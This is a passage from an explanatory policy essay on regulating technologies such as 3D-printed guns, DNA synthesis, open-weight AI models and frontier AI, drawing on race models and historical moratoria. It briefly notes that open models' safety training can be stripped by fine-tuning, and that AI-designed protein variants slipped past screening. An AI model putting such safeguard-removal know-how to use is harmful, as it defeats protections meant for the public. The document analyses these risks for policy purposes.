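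About a third of American states already restrict home-made guns without serial numbers. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) points out that the newest laws differ by regulating the machine. Police recovered and submitted to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Nobody knows how many of these were made with printers. According to Thubron, in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*, the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety claims that recoveries of printed guns in 20 cities rose by nearly 1,000 per cent in five years. A percentage increase that large is easier to reach when the starting number is small.

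New York passed the first 3D printer law in May 2026. *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* requires printers to check each file with a detection algorithm and block the printing of guns and certain gun parts. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut objects from solid material, including some descendants of the milling machines that Brown and Sharpe sold. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write the rules. The rules take effect a year after that, according to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*. If every step takes the full time allowed, the requirement will start around May 2029. If the working group decides that blocking is not feasible, the requirement will not start until the group decides that it is.

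The same New York budget package also makes it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or distribute gun blueprint files, according to the Governor's Office's *Keeping New Yorkers Safe*.

California's version became much weaker in the legislature. Earlier drafts would have required manufacturers to vouch for every printer model, banned sales of unlisted models from 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September 2026 depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. The department may stop checking if there is no standard by July 2029. If ASTM does publish one, the department must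 decide whether it shows that blocking is feasible, and then has up to two years to issue requirements. The sales ban would follow a year later, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). A standard published just before the July 2029 deadline could therefore delay the ban until 2032.

The Washington State Legislature considered a stricter bill, *House Bill 2321* (2026), which would have required blocking that even a user "with significant technical skill" could not defeat. It died in March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Twelve days later the governor signed a different bill, which the Washington Governor's Office's *Bill Actions* (2026) describes as regulating gun-making code and the manufacture of guns with printers or milling machines. Colorado also chose to regulate people's conduct.

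| State | What the measure regulates | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Printers, computer-controlled cutting machines and blueprints | Law; blocking required from about 2029 if feasible |
| California | New printers | Law; blocking required only if ASTM publishes a suitable standard |
| Washington, HB 2321 | New printers | Died in March |
| Washington, HB 2320 | Making guns with printers or milling machines, and gun code | Law |
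| Colorado, HB26-1144 | Knowingly printing working guns or parts | Law |

### Can a printer recognise a gun part?

Supporters of blocking compare it with existing software that searches large collections of designs for similar shapes. One company that sells such software told the Associated Press that the technology was mature and ready to use. The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' legislation, but its chairman, Bill Decker, said "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or take their print jobs elsewhere.

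Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, which suggests that a machine can enforce a rule of this kind, but central banks print patterns on their notes for machines to detect. A gun part has no such mark, and its designer has no reason to add one. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* that ordinary mechanical parts can also look like gun parts.

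Gun parts are presumably a tiny share of everything people print, so even an accurate filter could block mostly legitimate jobs. Suppose that 100 of every million print jobs are for gun parts, and that a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking one legitimate job in a thousand. For every million jobs, it would block about 1,000 legitimate ones, which is more than nine out of ten of the jobs it blocked. A stricter filter would catch more altered designs but would also block more legitimate jobs.

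The owner of a printer also controls the machine that is supposed to monitor them. Many hobbyists replace their printer's built-in software with open-source programs such as Marlin and Klipper. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that someone who wants to print guns can build a printer from widely available equipment. Printers are a good example of machines that help make machines. The RepRap project, which began in 2005, set out to design a printer that could print many of its own parts, and many home printers descend from its designs. California's law also exempts printers that people already own. Decker estimates there are over 3 million printers in the world, up from 30,000 in 2012.

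EFF's other objections concern users who never print a gun. Their printers may have to send designs to a company's servers for checking, which would expose private work and trade secrets. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) also objects to the effects on free speech and consumer rights. Manufacturers could use the requirement to lock customers into approved software. New York's law creates another risk by letting the state build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, to help companies develop detection software. The law orders safeguards against misuse, but if the library leaked, the state would have the same trouble recalling it as the State Department had with the Liberator.

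Restricting access to printers could take away its benefits. *From Ukraine’s War Effort to U.S. Restrictions* describes several hundred volunteers in more than 20 countries who print equipment for Ukraine, such as trench periscopes and drone parts. They can revise a design after hearing from soldiers and have a new prototype the next morning. A central factory would be easier to inspect, but it would adapt more slowly and be more vulnerable to bombing.

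Blocking would probably stop some people who download a file on impulse and own a recent printer with its original software. Whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks depends on how many printed guns such people make, and no published crime figures separate these users from skilled ones.

### DNA orders

Scientists publish the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria because doctors and vaccine makers need them. Nobody can recall these sequences either, so governments have concentrated on the companies that turn sequences into physical DNA. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of sequences of concern and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it.

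This kind of screening has a better chance of working than a filter inside a printer. The customer has to send the order to a company, so the check runs on equipment the customer doesn't control. If the software flags something, an employee can ask questions before shipping the order. A laboratory with a good reason can wait a day for an answer, while a hobbyist whose printer won't print a bracket may have nobody to ask.

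Screening rules are still patchy. In 2024 the US government told research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace this requirement within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, screening in the United States still depended on funding conditions and companies' own choices, so a company with no federally funded customers could skip it. Britain relies on voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of a wider biotechnology law.

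Altered designs are a problem here too. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of harmful proteins that existing screening software missed. They worked with the software's suppliers on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught most of the variants. Suppliers could update their screening everywhere within months because relatively few companies use it. A regulator could not update printers that never connect to the internet this way.

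Benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises instead of ordering it, could take away this advantage. A manufacturer can build screening into the machines and check who buys them, but the customer then has the machine, as with a 3D printer. The synthesizers still need specialised supplies, which gives their manufacturer some continuing control that the maker of a 3D printer for plastic usually lacks.

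### Why nobody can revoke an open-weight model

When an AI company offers a model only through its own servers, it can watch for misuse, block a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. If it publishes the trained parameters, or weights, anyone can run the model on a computer the company can't monitor, and can remove its safety training with a modest amount of further training. The company can stop offering the file and change the licence for new users, but neither step disables existing copies.

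Meta could not call back the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, after they leaked in 2023. It had given them to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove material that helped people download them, but copies kept circulating, and developers built a series of modified models on them. Meta then released the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download legally.

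Developers publish weights for several reasons. Meta argued in 2024 that it did not make its living by selling access to models, so it would lose less by giving them away than its competitors would. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and gains when more people use them. Open release helps Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba attract foreign users who might hesitate to send data to a Chinese server. OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed for years, released two open-weight models in August 2025. A government that wanted to end open release would therefore have to persuade or compel companies that are based in more than one country and have very different interests.

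Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In late 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. The gap can be larger or smaller for particular skills, so a regulator worried about cyberattacks would need to know the gap in hacking.

A four-month lag is little more than one turn of the software loop, by Forethought's estimate. A rule that kept closed models from offering a dangerous capability might delay its availability by only those four months if open developers continued as before. The delay could be longer if open developers had been learning from the closed models, because slowing closed development would then slow open development too.

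### What the law says about open models

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the technical documentation requirements, as long as they publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A model does not qualify for the exemption if its developer charges for it or forbids commercial use.

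The most capable models lose the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not it publishes the weights. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This could work for a closed model, but for an open one it would only stop further official distribution. The assessment before release is therefore the part of the law most likely to make a difference.

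American policy has moved towards protecting open release. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of the most capable closed models, but it exempted published weights, an exemption similar to the one for published encryption code. A company could have avoided the rule by publishing its weights, which would have spread the technology further than the exports the rule was supposed to stop. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and two months later its AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models.

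### The case for openness and the case against it

Open weights let outsiders check what a developer claims. A university researcher can test an open model without the developer's permission, study its internals, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. With a closed model, the company can change or withdraw the version the researcher was studying. Open models also let small companies compete without paying for a full training run, so newcomers may gain the most, as they did when access to patented mice became freer.

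The political argument is about who controls the technology. If a few companies own the only capable models, they can decide what everybody else may use them for, and a government can put pressure on all of those companies at once. A school or newspaper with its own copy of a model does not depend on the companies' goodwill. This argument resembles Zimmermann's case for PGP, and it becomes stronger as people rely on AI for more of their work.

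Opponents of openness argue first that publication is permanent. A developer tests a model before release and may miss an ability that users discover a year later. The company can then fix the mistake if the model is closed, but a decision to publish has to be right the first time, even though nobody knows what tools people will later combine with the model. Any developer can also publish without the others' agreement, so the least cautious company can decide for everyone else.

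Defenders of openness reply that an open model should be compared with what people can already do using search engines, textbooks and other models. Publishing a model that adds little to these does little extra harm. This argument is convincing for most models, but less so as models become more capable, because each has more to add. Openness also creates a problem specific to feedback loops, because a published model can help any developer build its successor, including developers that reject rules on how they use AI in research.

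Some of the benefits are available without publishing the weights. A company can give independent researchers deep access to a model on its own servers, or wait several months before release so that defenders can repair the weaknesses it finds. Waiting works best if other developers also wait, and it does not give a school or a newspaper a copy that nobody can take away.

### What a downloaded model still needs

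Printing a gun from a file takes a printer that costs a few hundred dollars. Running the largest AI models takes much more expensive hardware. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them could hold the model with little room to spare. Small companies can rent such a server, but few people have one at home.

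Building a successor to a public AI model takes far more hardware than running a single copy, and downloading the weights doesn't provide that hardware. Limits on compute could therefore slow the open part of the AI loop even after a model is public, but they would do little to stop one person from using the model for a harmful task.

This protection weakens with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card matched the best models of about a year earlier. A regulator who relies on scarce hardware therefore delays widespread access to a given level of capability, though the most capable systems of the day may still not run on a home computer.

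AI chips are easier to control than printers or ordinary computers because few companies can make them and large developers need thousands. Their use is harder to control, because a chip performs similar arithmetic whether it is running a medical model or helping to design a weapon. A DNA company, by contrast, can read the sequence a customer orders. Rules on chips, such as the export controls on China, therefore mostly restrict who can buy them and how many. To restrict what buyers do with them, a regulator would need information from the data centre or the developer.

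## Do spread-out economic incentives defeat regulation?

Most people who keep a technological feedback loop running don't intend to. A workshop buys a faster lathe to fill its orders, and the toolmaker spends part of the profit on designing the next one. A software company pays for an AI coding assistant because its competitors have one, and its subscription helps fund the assistant's successor. A regulator therefore has no single decision to reverse. Several well-known writers on technology concluded from this that bans are futile, because if one buyer or country stops, the others carry on. Their argument is strong when many people can build the next generation of a technology, but much weaker when only a few can, as with the most capable AI models.

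### The case that nobody can stop

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that all advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He also expected safety rules built into the machines to fail, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than a machine without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous version.

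In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler considered ways to stop research on AI and nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He argued that if some researchers refuse to take part, others will do the work, and if a country or an alliance bans the research, someone outside its control will take the lead. Popular movements can impose a ban only where the people hold power, so he feared that a very successful movement would leave a repressive state ahead.

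A worldwide ban would avoid that problem, but Drexler thought it would be hard to negotiate and enforce. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each with its own medical, military or commercial benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors would struggle to find software, and could never be sure about "some hacker in a basement". He thought only a world state of immense power could stop AI research for good, and considered that a solution of "bloodcurdling danger".

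The best-known exchange on the subject began in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in the magazine Wired. Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", meaning an end to the development of the most dangerous technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril* that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also pointed out that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it consisted of many separate projects that were making things smaller for different reasons. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would do it. Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, noted that governments had failed to prevent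 the spread of nuclear weapons technology, even though it is relatively easy to detect.

Joy accepted that the incentives were strong. He thought companies would find these technologies more lucrative than anything before them, and that this made control harder than in 1945, when governments could confine military nuclear research to their own laboratories. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings, and scientists who would report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

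His opponents accepted more control than the word "inevitable" suggests. Kurzweil supported regulatory oversight and what he called fine-grained relinquishment. In one of his examples, a tiny machine could copy itself only after fetching the instructions from a secure central server, so the server's operator could interrupt the copying loop at any time. Drexler wanted the democracies to use their technological lead to delay some dangerous work while they built defences. He also imagined sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Anyone could invent new devices inside them, but only information could leave, so the public would have time to review a design before anyone built it outside. Both men rejected stopping a whole field, but neither showed that controlling one part of it was hopeless.

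### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the argument a more careful theoretical basis, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, in his article "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Governments and companies are free to reject a technology, but a country that rejects a useful weapon may lose a war to one that has it, and a company that rejects a cheaper process may lose its customers. Others copy the winner. After repeated competition, the survivors use similar technologies, including many who would have preferred not to.

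Dafoe thinks that whether technological determinism holds depends on the scale. Politics and habit can decide which technologies one country uses for a few years, but competition leaves much less choice over centuries and across many rival countries. His theory is therefore a bigger problem for a permanent national ban than for a temporary one that covers all the main competitors.

If competition drives adoption, more competition should speed it up. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. They argue that leaders speed up adoption because they fear attack or coercion. On this evidence, governments should face less pressure in a world with two dominant powers than in one with ten equal powers, though two powers that fear each other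 could still put strong pressure on each other.

Economic history suggests that useful technology is not always adopted. Mokyr (1997) observed in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that few economies have left the choice of production methods entirely to competing firms. Some institution outside the market usually had to approve or license a new method. Existing producers had good reasons to resist, and a new technique also had to work with existing equipment. American television kept a low-quality picture for decades partly because broadcasts and receivers had to match. But Mokyr also thought that resistance could end suddenly and lead to a burst of innovation, and that foreign competition made it hard for an open economy to keep using outdated methods.

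Brown and Duguid argue in *Don't Count Society Out*, their reply to Joy, that a technology seems unstoppable when the forecaster leaves out the society in which people develop and use it. This is fair, but society may give an AI regulator less help than it gave the opponents of earlier machines. Much of the resistance in Mokyr's account came from established producers with something to lose, whereas some of the richest established companies today are selling AI. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that strong interest groups tend to drive attempts at a ban, and that a technology without powerful opponents develops until it is hard to stop.

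### A race in which everyone cuts corners

Competition can also change how carefully people build. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

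A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety level s, losing is worth (1 − e) × s to the other team, so that team would cut its own safety to as low as (1 − e) × s to win. The leader stays ahead only if the difference between the two safety levels, e × s, is no larger than its lead. The highest safety level that keeps it ahead is therefore 0.3 ÷ e. If e is 1, this level is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.6.

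Solving the model for full enmity, with capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, gives these average chances of a disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the risk because the best two are likely to be closer together, and because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also increases the risk, since a team that knows it is barely ahead can't take many precautions without losing its lead. Large differences in skill reduce the risk. If capabilities vary three times as widely, two teams without that knowledge take no risk, and five run a risk of 40 per cent.

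The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety work only slows a team down. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) suggest in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that companies may make AI easier to control simply because customers want a better coding assistant. In that case, companies would fund some of the safety work in order to compete.

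The model also has no regulator, and adding one changes the conclusion. In the two-team case without knowledge, each team has a 50 per cent chance of winning and then a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, so its chance of a safe victory is 25 per cent. If an inspector could hold both teams to full safety, each would still win half the time, and its chance of a safe victory would double. Both teams would therefore want the rule, provided it bound the other too. Publishing each company's progress could create a problem by showing rivals that the race is close, but a company could avoid this by reporting to the regulator in confidence.

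### One breach is enough

A ban may fail even if nearly everyone wants to obey it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each release something dangerous, and each honestly estimates the net benefit of releasing it. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. The release happens if a single person is optimistic enough, so the group acts more often than its average member thinks it should. Publishing an AI model's weights is such a decision.

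The same arithmetic applies to actors who break a ban for profit. If three actors are able to break it, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all three comply is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of at least one breach. With 20 such actors, the chance of at least one breach is 64 per cent.

| Able actors | Each has a 5% chance of breaking the ban | Each has a 1% chance |
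|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

A regulator can reduce the danger by limiting the number of actors or by making each one less likely to defect. Twenty actors with a 1 per cent chance each of defecting are about as safe as four with a 5 per cent chance each. Under either approach, the risk accumulates over time. If each actor has a 5 per cent chance of defecting every year, three actors have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one breach within ten years.

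The word "independently" matters a lot here because companies read the same research, face the same investors and watch one another. If they all responded to events identically, 20 companies would be no more likely than one to commit a first breach. But a first breach would then probably lead to others, because a company that was complying mainly to avoid falling behind would have less reason to keep complying.

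### How few companies can build the next generation

Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and any company that uses it to save money helps to pay for more of it. Far fewer companies can build a more capable successor. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all American, train general-purpose models at or near the frontier. Several Chinese companies follow, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The total is between five and ten, depending on how far behind a company can be and still count. If each had a 5 per cent chance of defecting, the risk that at least one would defect would be between 23 and 40 per cent.

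Few companies can afford to develop the most advanced AI. By common industry estimates, a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs around $50 billion to build and equip. In February 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investments that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend at least $175 billion. Much of this was for AI, including computing power that they rent to other developers. Anthropic said the same month that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. CNBC reported that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and still used up some $8 billion in cash.

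A company that spends more than it earns depends on investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers, and any of them can refuse to fund or supply it. There are fewer of them than there are customers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, and TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines, manufactures nearly all of the advanced AI chips made outside China. A regulator who wants to limit the training of new models could work through these companies without persuading users to give up AI.

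An American gambling law shows how regulation can work when demand is widespread. In 2006 Congress stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to unlawful gambling sites. According to Sandberg, people could still get around the law, but it kept a large online gambling market aimed at Americans from growing. Millions of people wanted to gamble, but far fewer financial companies handled the payments, and those companies had far more to lose by breaking the law than by obeying it.

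However, concentration also makes regulation politically harder, because a few rich companies can organise against a rule more easily than the public can organise for it. These companies also employ most of the people who understand the technology well enough to write the rule.

### Rules that change what pays

The law already helps to determine which technologies make money, but the futility argument usually treats incentives as fixed. Bryan and Teodoridis divide the regulator's options into restrictions in advance, withdrawal of a product from the market, and liability for the harm it does. If companies get the profits of being first without paying for the damage, they will race to market even when they know about dangers that the regulator has missed. Liability makes them pay for some of that damage. If liability is too strong, they will innovate too little, because an inventor never receives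 the full benefit of a breakthrough that others build on.

Liability can also work through suppliers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo studied American makers of medical implants. Around 1990, patients harmed by faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of plastic for them. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling such materials for permanent implants because the sales were tiny compared with the cost of lawsuits. Patenting of new implants fell sharply, even though nobody had banned implants or research on them, while the suppliers kept inventing new plastics. An AI regulator could have a similar effect by making cloud providers liable for what developers train on their computers. This could also block useful AI, just as patients lost useful implants along with dangerous ones.

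Governments have other ways to change what is profitable. They can require insurance, so that a company with poor safety pays a higher premium, or subsidise it, as the United States did for nuclear power. They can buy only from developers who meet a standard, or license some kinds of research and not others. They can also make compliance a condition of access to their markets.

Such measures affect the direction of invention as well as its speed. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the European Union's carbon market increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 per cent among the companies it covered, without reducing their other patenting. Sometimes regulation just reduces invention. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) examined French labour rules that apply only to companies with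 at least 50 employees. Companies just below that size became less likely to innovate when their market grew, because growth would bring them under the rules. The paper estimated that this reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5 per cent.

These effects are modest, and neither policy was meant to stop a technology. But they show that companies respond to the costs a government imposes, even when all their competitors still want to make money. A rule aimed at the feedback loop could, for example, make a company pay for outside testing each time it uses a new model to develop the next one, without restricting ordinary sales.

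Choosing the right target may be the greater difficulty. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the EU's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, ran to over 100 pages without mentioning large language models. They also cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and align with their users' intentions, so a limit on size could hold back research that would make AI safer. They generally prefer liability to bans, except where the harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. Liability is less helpful if the harm is too large for any company to pay for or would leave nobody to sue.

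### When breaking the rule pays

Whether a company obeys depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. Suppose a company could earn $2 billion by secretly using an AI system for banned research. If inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $8 billion to make the research unprofitable on average. With a 90 per cent chance, about $2.2 billion is enough.

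The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $13 billion, the maximum would be about $390 million, too little to deter the company in this example even if inspectors were certain to catch it. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, exclusion from the European market would cost it $2.6 billion a year. The threat of one year's exclusion would be enough to deter it if inspections were good, but not if they were poor.

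Governments are harder to deter than companies. Nobody can exclude a large country from its own market, and it may value a military lead more than any trade it loses. Defection can also become more attractive when others comply, because a country that continues after every other has stopped gains a lead as well as the technology itself. For this reason, Drexler warned democracies against stopping alone.

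Even governments within one country can undercut each other. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. Private funders continued to support the work, and Sandberg describes how American states paid for stem cell research to keep it from moving abroad. The states wanted the jobs and the scientists. A government that expects AI to affect the military balance has a stronger motive, and only an agreement that its rivals can check is likely to persuade it to hold back.

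### What the futility argument has to assume

Sandberg compared many attempts to restrict technologies and found that bans can work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority can decide on the ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was fully effective. Frontier AI requires large, visible infrastructure, but the incentives to develop it are very strong. No single authority controls it, though most of its leading developers are subject to either the US or the Chinese government.

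Vinge's claim that someone else will get there first depends on the assumption that someone else can. This was reasonable for encryption software, which a volunteer could write at home. It fails for training frontier models if the rule covers all of the few companies with enough compute. A new competitor would need chips from the same suppliers and might take years to acquire enough of them. The assumption still holds between the United States and China, because each has companies that could continue if the other country stopped.

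Drexler's hacker in the basement depends on secrecy, which is possible for a program but difficult for a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Inspectors would find it harder to see what happens inside the data centre than to locate it, because a company could run banned experiments alongside permitted ones. Concentration therefore helps a regulator know where to look, but the regulator still needs access to the company's records.

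The argument also overlooks what a ban can achieve before it fails. Sandberg discusses a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, as long as scientific and technological development continues. Even if this is true, a ban could still delay a technology by ten years, or allow safer technologies to arrive first. Sandberg thinks the order in which technologies arrive is often a matter of chance, and that governments could influence it.

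A partial ban may disrupt a feedback loop more than it reduces the use of a product. Sandberg finds that research and commercial development are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work in organisations that obey the law and need funding. Drug prohibition failed to stop people from taking drugs, but it drastically reduced scientific research on them. Similarly, if building better AI models were banned, criminals could keep using a copied model but would struggle to hide the chips, money and specialists needed to build its successor.

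This advantage should last longest at the frontier, because older levels of capability keep getting cheaper to reach. Even there, it should last only if each new generation costs more to build than the last.

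## Has a profitable technology ever been stopped or slowed?

Technologies have been stopped or slowed several times, though often in only one country or for only a few years. Biologists paused some genetic engineering for about seven months in 1974 and 1975. From 1978 to 2013, the United States did not start building any nuclear reactor that it later finished. An international treaty ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases are evidence against the claim that competition always defeats restraint. They are weaker evidence that anyone could restrain AI, because most of the technologies either had not yet made much money or had substitutes.

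### How researchers collected the cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then investigated three: nuclear power; geoengineering, which could mean cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere; and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

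AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have risked its standing with doctors as well as a fine. Regulators also tend to refuse approval, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something useful. AI Impacts itself raises the most serious doubt, that nobody knows who would have made money from these technologies. Cooling the planet may be worth trillions to the world, but no company could charge everyone who benefited.

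*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, covers a much wider range of cases, including technologies that people neglected as well as ones they gave up on purpose. English investors, for example, ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks governments have shown more restraint than we would expect if they had simply followed their interests. But he finds that the reason was often cost or a quarrel between officials, and only sometimes caution.

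In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) studied protests against technologies whose developers or dangers resembled those of AI. He estimates that protests raised the chance of Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the chance of Germany's closure of its nuclear plants by 10 to 30. As he acknowledges, he spent only two to four hours on each case and has joined AI protests himself, so the figures are best read as informed guesses.

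In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) chose his cases differently. He studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. His list therefore includes a clear failure, the American controls on encryption. He concludes that control works better when the people involved agree on what is acceptable and when there are physical objects to inspect.

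AI Impacts and Harrison searched only for cases in which restraint happened. Their cases can prove that restraint is possible, but they can't show how often it works, because nobody has counted the attempts. Ten successes might be half of 20 attempts or a twentieth of 200.

Historians dispute the famous story that the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, banned firearms for 250 years. Maas lists the ban, and Noel Perrin made the story popular in his book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). The shogunate restricted gunmaking and ownership but never abolished guns, and the historian David Howell has described how common they were in farming villages, where people used them against animals that ate the crops. Japan was also at peace for most of the period, so its rulers had little reason to want better guns.

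### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, so he postponed the work. By the summer of 1973 other scientists had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the gene worked.

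In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in the journal *Science* asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined genes from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. They admitted that they had almost no data and were acting on a potential danger. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method they were asking others not to use in these ways.

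Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules. Vermeer notes that a Soviet delegation joined the consensus.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines set a level of protection for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never made the guidelines law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could enforce them by withdrawing the money. Private companies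 did not have to comply, although many did.

Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. But the feared dangers did not appear, and the NIH began to relax the rules. In January 1980, it loosened the requirements for many experiments with one strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80 per cent of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

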